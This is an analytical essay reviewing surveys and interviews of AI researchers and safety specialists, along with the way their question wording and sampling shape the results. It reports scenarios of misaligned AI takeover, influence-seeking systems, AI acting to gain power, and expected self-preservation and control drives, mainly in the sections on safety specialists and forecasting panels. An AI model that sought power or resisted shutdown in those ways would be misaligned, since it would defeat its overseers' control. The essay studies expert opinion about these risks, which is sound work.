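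But 51 per cent of the same respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24 per cent disagreed. The researchers didn't define AGI, so some respondents may have had something modest in mind. Even so, it is hard to say the group sees AI only as normal technology when half of it expects machines with general intelligence.

Only 5 per cent of respondents who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't think it inevitable. Because nearly all the respondents who expect AGI named something else, the 3.4 per cent figure is very weak evidence of how many researchers expect extremely capable AI, and the abstract's claim that only 3 per cent "prioritise" existential risks is too strong.

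O'Donovan and colleagues reasonably object that asking AI researchers for probabilities, as surveys such as ESPAI do, treats them as if they had special access to the future, and that an average forecast can hide how uncertain they are. But a survey that avoids forecasts can't show what researchers expect. O'Donovan and colleagues also warn readers not to take too much from their results, and acknowledge that the people who chose to answer may not represent the field.

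### Doubts about today's methods

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the result as a finding about scaling up large language models, although the survey asked about "current AI approaches", which is broader. The article also called the respondents industry experts, but AAAI (2025) reports that 67 per cent worked mainly in academia, 19 per cent in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per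 cent those on robots and other AI with a physical body, so the 76 per cent may not refer to all 475 respondents.

A researcher can doubt that the current approach will lead to AGI and still expect another to succeed. Many respondents seem to have had another approach in mind. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system that reasons as well as a person. Someone with this view could expect AGI within 20 years and could even expect it to be unusually reliable, since AAAI's panel values formal reasoning for its guarantees of correctness.

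In a less famous result from the same survey, around 60 per cent of respondents disagreed that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. AAAI calls a system factual if it doesn't output false statements, and trustworthy if it is also robust, understandable and respectful of human values. Of the surveys in this group, this one came closest to asking whether AI will make few errors.

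But the question was only about what would happen "soon", so a researcher could be pessimistic about the following few years and still expect an almost error-free machine eventually. Respondents were thinking about systems like those of late 2024, when the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic got fewer than half the questions right on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Also, 59 per cent agreed that trustworthiness as currently formulated is ill-defined, which makes it hard to know what they thought wouldn't be solved.

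### Surveys of benefits, risks and rules

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) surveyed 2,352 US-based scientists who had published AI-related papers. They responded in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, though an article from this research came out in 2025. Respondents rated how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, on a scale from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). The average rating was 5.3 for improving people's health and 5.2 for giving some people too much power. None of the ten effects concerned AI's goals, its reliability or people's ability to control it.

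Bao's method is still a useful check on Field's two world views, because it sorts people by their pattern of answers instead of linking statements. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary of the 2025 article, the largest group, 41 per cent of the scientists, expected both high risks and high benefits, while 29 per cent were ambiguous, 21 per cent were positive and about 10 per cent were sceptical. The questions differ from Field's, so the results can't refute his, but they suggest that dividing researchers into enthusiasts and worriers would misdescribe many of them.

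The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pasquini, McClain and colleagues, 2025) compared the American public with 1,013 AI experts. The two groups differed widely in their enthusiasm and predictions, but both wanted more control over how AI affects their own lives and worried about too little regulation. People can want that control without fearing that an AI will stop obeying its makers.

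*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) asked academic AI experts and members of the public to judge 71 short scenarios about AI, rating how likely each one was separately from its risks, benefits and overall value. This format would suit a question about the near-perfect executor view better than a single rating of concern, because respondents could call a scenario both alarming and unlikely.

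The most recent answers come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which consulted 272 experts on AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. These experts are not typical AI researchers, and each rated the severity of only those risks within their expertise. On average, they gave AI misalignment about a 17 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and 9 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society.

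They gave AI with dangerous capabilities a higher figure, 21.5 per cent without new precautions. The definition of that risk covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and systems that fail, so the figure includes both an AI that skilfully pursues a wrong goal and one that breaks down at a bad moment.

### The same worry at 9 per cent and 86 per cent

These surveys seem to differ widely on how worried AI experts are. Much of the difference probably comes from the type of question asked. Four of the surveys cover concerns about false or misleading information, under slightly different names.

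| Survey | What respondents did | Share choosing false information |
|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Named the one thing that most worried them | 8.8% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Chose three risks out of 24 | 22.1% |
| AAAI, 2024–25 | Picked out pressing ethical challenges | 75% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Rated each of eleven scenarios | 86% |

The surveys differ in both their respondents and their question format, so they don't show that concern about false information fell from 86 to 9 per cent within a year. People who can name only one worry have to leave out others that they might call serious if they rated each one separately. Only 3.4 per cent of the UCL respondents named existential risk, while 77 per cent of Field's thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The difference in format may explain this gap too, since one person could easily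 give both answers.

The surveys' answers about AGI are broadly consistent. In Field's survey, 27 per cent agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, close to the 24 per cent of AAAI respondents who didn't call success through current approaches unlikely. The UCL finding that 51 per cent think AGI inevitable doesn't contradict either result. If 76 per cent of a group doubt the current approaches and 51 per cent think AGI inevitable, at least 27 per cent must expect it to arrive by some other route.

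Other differences are harder to explain. About half of Field's respondents expected self-preservation and control drives to emerge in advanced AI, whereas the median ESPAI respondent gave less than a 50% chance that even a few leading systems would act to gain power by 2043. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Field's statement concerned "sufficiently advanced" AIs and gave no date. But Field's sample was also small and drew partly on his own contacts, so his figure may be too high. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also notes that experts have not reached a consensus on how likely loss of control is.

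Field's result also conflicts with the UCL team's interpretation that researchers see AI as normal technology. One UCL respondent thought people should know how AI works in the way they know how a washing machine works, but people don't expect a normal technology like a washing machine to develop a drive to stay switched on. Field's result doesn't conflict with the answers the UCL team collected, because the team never asked whether AI would develop drives of its own.

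## What AI safety specialists and forecasting panels have been asked

People who discuss the near-perfect executor view usually attribute it to AI safety specialists. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed those specialists several times since 2020, mostly about how likely a catastrophe is and how it might happen, and much less about how well an AI would carry out its goals.

### Two probabilities from 44 specialists

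In May 2021, Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term AI risk, and he published the replies in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). The recipients worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, MIRI, Open Philanthropy or the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied (38 per cent), and none gave DeepMind as their employer.

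Both questions were about the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20 per cent for this happening because of too little technical safety research, and 30 per cent for it happening because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". Answers to the second question ranged from 2 per cent or less to at least 96 per cent.

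That wording covers both an AI that pursues the wrong goal almost perfectly and one that is simply incompetent. For example, an AI told to deliver grain during a famine hasn't done what people wanted if it sends the grain to the wrong port by mistake. One respondent who answered 50 per cent explained that the figure included futures in which AI never becomes advanced enough to do what people want, and that on a narrower reading their answer was closer to 15 per cent.

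Respondents' comments suggest that they imagined very different kinds of AI. One, who answered 96 per cent, expected "empty optimizers producing paperclips". Another answered 50 per cent but pictured an AI that behaves like a person obsessed with mathematics rather than a pure optimiser. A third gave a 94 per cent chance that people will build AGI but only a 2 per cent chance of disaster from AI not doing what its users intended. That respondent may have expected AI to follow its users' intentions almost perfectly or only adequately.

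In 2017, Bensinger estimated that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10 per cent chance to a claim close to his later survey question about safety research. In the 2021 survey, only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58 per cent) did. He thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but he also became less sure that his estimate had been right.

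### Five routes to catastrophe

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed a similar group in August 2020 and published the results in 2021. They invited 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied (56 per cent). Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to be the explanation. They could also choose "other scenarios".

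| Scenario | What happens | Would a near-perfect executor fit? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Yes, one with a wrong goal |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Developers accidentally train several AIs to seek influence, and people lose all influence over the future | Yes, but less coherent AIs would too |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about | Yes, but less coherent AIs would too |
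| War | AI makes a war between people catastrophic | Yes, an obedient one |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe | Yes, an obedient one |

The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for other scenarios was 20 per cent. But respondents disagreed a lot, and every scenario had at least one supporter who gave it 70 per cent or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median confidence rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

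The "Superintelligence" scenario is closest to the view that people attribute to safety specialists, but the typical specialist gave it only about a 10 per cent chance of being the cause if an AI catastrophe occurred. Someone who also put the chance of such a catastrophe at 20 per cent would give the scenario an overall probability of about 2 per cent.

That 2 per cent isn't the probability of a near-perfect executor, because the scenario also requires a single system, hostile goals and a rapid rise to power. A researcher who expects many such executors to emerge over 30 years could reasonably give the scenario a very low probability. Respondents also had to assume a catastrophe, so their answers don't cover what AI would be like if things went well, and they would include Barak's faithful machines only if somebody misused one.

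Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said they had become less confident in the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. The surveyors suggested this was because respondents now expected a different catastrophe to happen first, though respondents may instead have come to doubt that AI would be so coherent or so competent. Misaligned AI remained a major concern, and the median respondent gave a combined 50 per cent to the three scenarios in which AIs pursue the wrong goals.

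### Guests at a summit

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The question didn't mention AI, so extinction or disempowerment caused by nuclear war or a pandemic would also count.

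The guests' views on where to direct more resources better indicate the kind of AI they worried about. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which, for example, a government uses AI to make its rule permanent. They leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI, averaging −0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2. At first sight, these specialists had become more worried about obedient AI than disobedient AI.

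But guests were judging where extra effort would be most useful, and a topic can deserve more effort because few people work on it. One critic complained that the organisers had recommended memos promoting work on human takeover, though an organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading them. In any case, a dictator doesn't need a near-perfect executor, since a surveillance system that misidentifies one person in twenty could still help a government crush its opponents.

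### What specialists say when they can explain

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven experts accepted, at least to some degree, the story of takeover by a misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer recorded only the views that came up, so the other eight may also have had opinions on it. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews leave out a group that many people associate with the near-perfect executor view.

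One of the two who rejected the story, Alex Turner, said that AI systems had not turned out to be "literal genies". When a user asks a language model for a short program that prints a cute message at login, the model usually works out the unstated details. Turner still thought a takeover was possible if a person ordered one. His example was a North Korean order to kill everyone in the United States without revealing who was behind it. An AI would have to be extremely capable to do this, so Turner accepted that AI could become very good at carrying out goals, even though he rejected the idea that it would pursue them literally.

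Adam Gleave took the AI takeover scenario seriously, but thought an AI no smarter than himself could be dangerous if it ran cheaply and made a thousand copies of itself.

Some interviewees also made forecasts about competence, although nobody had asked them how reliably an AI would achieve its goals:

- Daniel Filan expected AI to become far better than people at most relevant tasks but to struggle with some unusual cases for a long time.
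- Ryan Greenblatt gave about a 40 per cent chance that the first systems to automate most human labour would seem much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others.
- Richard Ngo expected AI to remain much better at short tasks than at long ones, so that a system able to work alone for a month would already have published physics papers.

All three were describing AI at around human level. Omohundro's argument is about systems that have had time to improve themselves, so an interviewee could accept it and still expect the first human-level systems to be uneven.

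Two interviewees criticised MIRI for relying on idealised models such as AIXI, a mathematical agent that maximises its expected reward with unlimited computing power. Evan Hubinger defended that research, arguing that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. Researchers could use AIXI for that reason without believing that real AI would resemble it.

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed a larger and more typical group of 97 machine learning researchers. Gates chose nearly all of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, and only a few worked on the long-term risks of AI. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that "highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended" and that this is dangerous.

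At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 95 who responded called the argument valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Some may have changed their minds. Others may have accepted one half of the argument and rejected the other, since a machine can fail to do what its designers intended without being dangerous. One common objection was that AI doesn't need to be perfectly aligned.

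As with ESPAI's question about Russell's problem, researchers can agree with Gates's statement even if they expect advanced AI to be muddled, and should disagree if they expect it to be an obedient, near-perfect executor. The main questions in these surveys and interviews did not cover how coherent advanced AI would be or how often it would fail to achieve its own goals.

### A panel that makes checkable forecasts

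The Forecasting Research Institute has come closer to asking about competence. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, the institute's monthly surveys of AI experts and the public. Members forecast events whose outcomes can be checked later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that repeatedly surveying the same people, as LEAP does, may help separate real changes of mind from noise, which is difficult when each survey reaches different people.

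AI researchers are a minority of the experts on LEAP's panel. The 277 experts who answered *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. When the panel launched, only 20 of its 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments.

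The mix of experts seems to make little difference to the answers. The institute compared the groups of experts across the early questions and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20 significant differences.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports panel members' forecasts, made in spring 2026, of when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it by 2050. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a top-tenth professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. If an accountant's job consists of 50 such tasks, an AGI could still do five of them badly, including spotting fraud.

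The panel question that came closest to addressing reliability used a benchmark from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the longest software tasks, in hours of work for a human expert, that an AI can complete at a set success rate. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would succeed at eight-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030. Superforecasters expected this by 2028. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so these dates may prove too late.

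An 80 per cent success rate still means failing one task in five. If a project consists of five such tasks, all of them have to succeed, and failures are independent, then

chance that the whole project succeeds = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

An AI that succeeded at 99.9 per cent of the tasks would complete the project 99.5 per cent of the time. Panelists did not have to forecast when, or whether, AI would reach that level. The benchmark also records only whether an AI fails, not whether it failed because it was pursuing a different goal or because it had lost track of the task.

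Forecasts of capability can also go out of date before the next survey. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 per cent of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that this was five problems out of 15, so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds. Even so, the median expert had underestimated how quickly AI would improve on this benchmark.

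### From what AI can do to how it behaves

A researcher can correctly predict a system's benchmark score and still be wrong about what the system will do with its abilities. The panel's forecasts of harm are somewhat more closely related to behaviour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Panel members most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

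The type of event, such as an infrastructure error or a cyberattack, doesn't reliably show whether the AI that caused it was a "hot mess", in Sohl-Dickstein's phrase, or obedient and very capable. An "error" in a power grid might come from an AI that pursued a badly worded target with great skill. As with ESPAI's questions about "at least some" systems, a high chance of one event also doesn't mean that the typical system is unreliable. If a million AI systems each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing such an event by 2050, the probability of at least one would be about 63 per cent.

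The panel also estimated the chance of a much larger catastrophe, in which AI leads to the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10 per cent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Both optimists and pessimists said faster progress would be more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt. This reason applies whether or not AI pursues its goals consistently.

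Forecasts of AI's benefits are also a poor guide to how well experts expect it to execute its goals. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the median expert expected life expectancy in the United States to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 85 if it is slow. An AI could contribute to that gain while making many mistakes, because laboratory tests and clinical trials can weed out the drugs that don't work, even if those are 49 of every 50 it proposes.

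### Sorting experts into doctrines

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts expert opinion into three groups, using essays, interviews, social media posts and other statements instead of a survey. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect whoever first builds superintelligence to control it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Supporters of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, and probably to die out. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human jobs without overturning the world's political and economic order.

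A near-perfect executor could appear under any of the three doctrines. It would be obedient under the dominance doctrine, it would have the wrong goal under the extinction doctrine, and it might do a job such as bookkeeping very well under the replacement doctrine. Amadori and colleagues sort opinions by how powerful AI will become and who will control it, so an expert's doctrine doesn't show whether she expects AI to be coherent or to make few errors.

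Their one broad claim about competence is that "virtually all experts" who think superintelligence is feasible soon also expect people to be unable to control it unless someone solves the alignment problem first. The main argument is that superintelligence would be much better than people at planning and carrying out plans. They give no count to support "virtually all", and much of the agreement follows from their definition of superintelligence as AI that surpasses the brightest humans in every domain, which would include planning. As with HLMI, an AI could meet this definition without being near-perfect.

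Two of the four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligent AI, and two work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Their affiliations may help explain which differences they chose to emphasise, though they don't make the categories wrong. Whether superintelligence will end in disaster is central to their employers' work, and that question separates the extinction doctrine from the other two. They also named that doctrine after its worst outcome, although they acknowledge that it includes futures in which people survive. One source they cite for it is a document by Conjecture co-founder Connor Leahy and others.

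Researchers who study reliability might have divided experts differently, for example into those who expect AI disasters to come from skilful pursuit of a wrong goal and those who expect accidents. The scheme has no obvious place for experts who expect superintelligent AI to cause terrible accidents without taking over. Barak has no obvious place in it either, if he is right that people can build obedient superintelligence and no single company or country ends up dominating the rest.

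Amadori and colleagues admit that many experts don't fit neatly into one doctrine. They discuss Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, under all three. They cite his essay on export controls for the dominance doctrine and his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe for the extinction doctrine, and they say his essay on the benefits of AI embodies the replacement doctrine.

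## How wording, sampling and silence change the answer

If a survey asked thousands of AI researchers whether advanced AI will be a near-perfect executor of its goals, the result would depend partly on what they believe. It would also depend on how the question was worded, who received it, who replied, how the surveyors reported the answers and how long ago they asked. Existing surveys show how large some of these effects can be.

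### Every task or every job

ESPAI has two questions about when machines will be able to replace human workers, one about every *task* (HLMI) and one about every *occupation*. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, operating and talking to patients, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. But Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of the automation of all occupations by 2116. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

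The researchers don't know why. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating when all human jobs would be automated, respondents also had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be, and think of a job that would be among the last. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may give a later date than someone who has considered tasks in the abstract.

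The format of a question can change the answer even when the milestone stays the same. The surveyors randomly assigned respondents to one of two formats, so the two groups should have held similar opinions. The first group received three dates and gave the probability of HLMI by each one. The second received three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and gave the number of years until HLMI would be that likely. The first group put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. A survey with only one format would have reported either 2057 or 2040.

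Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and showed half of them an extra example about bias in AI models. The example had no detectable effect on the answers. But a similarly small change of wording produced higher estimates for catastrophe through loss of control than for catastrophe from AI in general. Surveyors can't easily tell in advance which changes will matter. A question about near-perfect executors might also have to use the word "coherent", and the researchers in the "hot mess" dispute could not agree on what it means.

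### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The largest known effect of this kind comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, who asked college graduates about the risk of human extinction from AI. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5 per cent, or 1 in 20. Others first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

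The two versions differed in both format and examples, so the comparison can't show which caused the gap. It's also unclear which answer was closer to what people believed. Asking for a percentage may lead people to choose whole numbers, while listing freak accidents may lead them to choose a tiny probability.

Critics have used this result to question ESPAI's median of 5 per cent for extinction or similar disempowerment. Grace replies that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001 per cent, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave answers above 10 per cent, which are hard to explain as misreported tiny estimates. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9 per cent, and those who had thought little about them gave 5 per cent, although one might expect people with more experience of small probabilities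 to give lower figures. These are good reasons to doubt that ESPAI's figure is wrong by a factor of 750,000, but they don't rule out a factor of five or ten.

The format would probably matter less for a question about near-perfect executors, because many researchers might give answers such as 20 or 60 per cent, which are far from one in a million. It could still matter a good deal for people who think a near-perfect executor is very unlikely.

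### The silent 85 per cent

In 2023, 15 per cent of the researchers whom ESPAI reached took part. Of those who saw Russell's argument, 54 per cent called the problem at least very important. If *s* is the share of the silent 85 per cent who would have agreed, then

share of all invitees who agree = 0.15 × 0.54 + 0.85 × *s* = 0.081 + 0.85*s*

Based on the replies alone, the share who agree could be anywhere from about 8 per cent, if none of the researchers who didn't reply would have agreed, to about 93 per cent, if all of them would have. The majority disappears if fewer than about 49.3 per cent of them would have agreed, which is less than five points below the figure among respondents.

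A larger survey isn't necessarily more representative. The UCL survey analysed 4,260 responses, but O'Donovan and colleagues had invited 99,516 people. They give a response rate of 7.6 per cent, counting everyone who started the survey, while Grace gives 4 per cent, counting only the responses in the final analysis. On her measure, 51 per cent of respondents could think AGI inevitable while the share among all invitees was anywhere from 2 to 98 per cent.

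These limits are so wide because they allow the silent researchers to be unanimous, which is hardly likely. A more realistic calculation assumes that people who agree were *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else. Then

share of all invitees who agree = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.46*k*)

| How likely people who agree were to reply, compared with others | Share of all invitees who agree |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 70% |
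| Two-thirds as likely | 64% |
| Equally likely | 54% |
| 1.17 times as likely | 50% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 44% |
| Twice as likely | 37% |
| Three times as likely | 28% |

The view would therefore lose its majority if people who hold it were only slightly more likely to reply than those who don't, but they would have to be much more likely to reply for the true share to be as low as a quarter.

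### What is known about the people who didn't reply

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The two groups differed most in employment. People in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which implies that everyone else was at least one and a half times as likely to reply. Women were 66 per cent as common among respondents, though they made up only about a tenth of each group. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84 per cent as likely.

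If opinions about Russell's problem affected replies about as strongly as working in industry did, *k* would be between 1.5 and 2 in one direction or the other, and the true share would be between 37 and 70 per cent. That range is much narrower than 8 to 93 per cent, but the true share could still be less than half.

The effect of opinion was probably smaller than that, because most people had to decide whether to take part before they saw the questions. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50. According to Grace, about 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could see only the first three pages, the third of which mentions extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end. Grace calculated that even if the missing 5 per cent were the least concerned, and the least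 concerned 5 per cent of the rest skipped the extinction question, the median answer to that question would still be 5 per cent.

Some invitees knew what to expect, because the emails named the organisers and linked to earlier, well-publicised surveys. In 2024, Grace asked people who declined the survey to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned the consequences they expected from such research, such as drawing attention away from other problems with AI. Twelve replies are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that some researchers decline because of their opinions.

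The 2016 survey provides another check, because it had a somewhat higher response rate but the same 5 per cent median for extremely bad outcomes. If worried researchers were much more likely to reply, the higher response rate should have brought in more unworried researchers and lowered the median. However, the surveys had similar organisers and invitations, so a bias could have affected all of them equally.

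Grace's best evidence that activists didn't produce the result is that respondents who had given these machines little thought also had a median of 5 per cent. Few people fill in a survey to promote a cause they have barely considered. This evidence supports the median for catastrophe more than it supports the 54 per cent for Russell's problem. So many people chose 5 per cent that the median would stay there even if a fair number of answers changed, whereas the 54 per cent would shift with every respondent added or removed.

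*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That bias would be the opposite of the one critics of ESPAI usually have in mind. Optimists about the field might be especially likely to expect AI that achieves whatever goal it has, whether or not that prospect worries them.

### Who was on the list

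A survey can describe only the people on its list, even if everyone invited replies. The UCL team drew its names from four categories of AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them in a journal. Its list of 165,226 authors is far broader than ESPAI's and includes social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it as a tool. Other surveyors choose people by their experience or through their own contacts.

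| Survey | Source of names | Staff of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at six leading publication venues | People in industry less likely to reply |
| UCL, 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | People with experience or publications on AI risks | 9 of the 227 who gave their type of employer were at frontier AI companies |

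*Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited respondents at a conference and through its authors' professional networks. It reports that its sample had too few people from industry relative to their influence.

Staff of the leading laboratories know the most about the newest systems, but few of them appear on any kind of survey list. They may publish less than academics, and their employers may discourage them from answering. Even a random sample would include too few of them for a general survey to show much about their views. If 2 per cent of conference authors worked at the leading laboratories, a random sample of 2,778 would include about 56 of them, and a question put to a quarter of the sample would reach only 14. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more than 1,200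 laboratory employees have signed a statement asking the American government to help prepare for a possible slowdown, but a list of signatures includes only people who agree.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised ESPAI in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* for leaving out AI ethics conferences such as FAccT. She ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers, and she suspected that the survey attracted junior people with less email to answer. The citation figures suggest she was right about this. But senior researchers gave similar answers to the question about extremely bad outcomes. Among those with at least 1,000 citations, 59 per cent gave such outcomes a probability of 5 per cent or more, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents.

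Other comparisons also suggest that the sampling list matters less than it might. The median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 5 per cent in both industry and academia, and HLMI forecasts by authors from ESPAI's four newer venues differed from the rest by about three months. However, "industry" covers far more than the leading laboratories, and none of these comparisons concerns how well AI will carry out its goals.

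Surveying an event's audience instead of sampling from a list can change the answer a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University that used nearly the same question about extinction or disempowerment as ESPAI. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in ESPAI. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains most of the gap. The Harvard survey also added a word to the question, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and took place more than two years later. With at least four differences between the surveys, nobody can say how much each contributed to the gap.

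### ESPAI and its critics

Scientific American also reported objections to the survey's content. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part, saying many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume HLMI will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

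Dietterich's point about assumptions is a reason to report such answers carefully. If a researcher thinks HLMI has a 50 per cent chance of ever existing, and a 10 per cent chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome if it does, she puts the overall chance of such an outcome from HLMI at 5 per cent. But the three questions about extinction or disempowerment didn't ask respondents to assume HLMI would exist, and their medians were at least as high.

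Van Erven's complaint applies even to the control question, because the cause it names is vague. A researcher can't say much about how well an AI would pursue its goals if the question doesn't describe the AI.

Critics also pointed to the survey's funders. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on the risks of AI. Grace and colleagues list Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders of the survey itself.

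Grace answers that money for this kind of research has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, to encourage people of all opinions to reply. She thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it as a favour. She also points to her 2022 essay of counterarguments and says opinions within AI Impacts vary more than people think.

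This is a convincing reply to the suspicion that the surveyors rigged their results, but a less convincing one about the choice of questions, which a surveyor's interests can influence without any dishonesty. ESPAI has three versions of a question about human extinction and no question about how coherent AI will be. Organisers more interested in reliability might have included more questions about errors and fewer about extinction.

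O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating AI researchers as forecasters. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describing its own survey, values experts' answers as evidence of how they perceive risk, not for their "predictive power". Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. She defends asking for them because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and even rough guesses are enough to disprove that. She adds that every AI policy depends on guesses about the future, and that well-informed people's guesses are often better than the ones policymakers make without noticing.

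The UCL team's other criticism, that ESPAI hides the variety of opinion, is only partly fair. A single median does hide it, but Grace and colleagues also published the spread of answers. 64 per cent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

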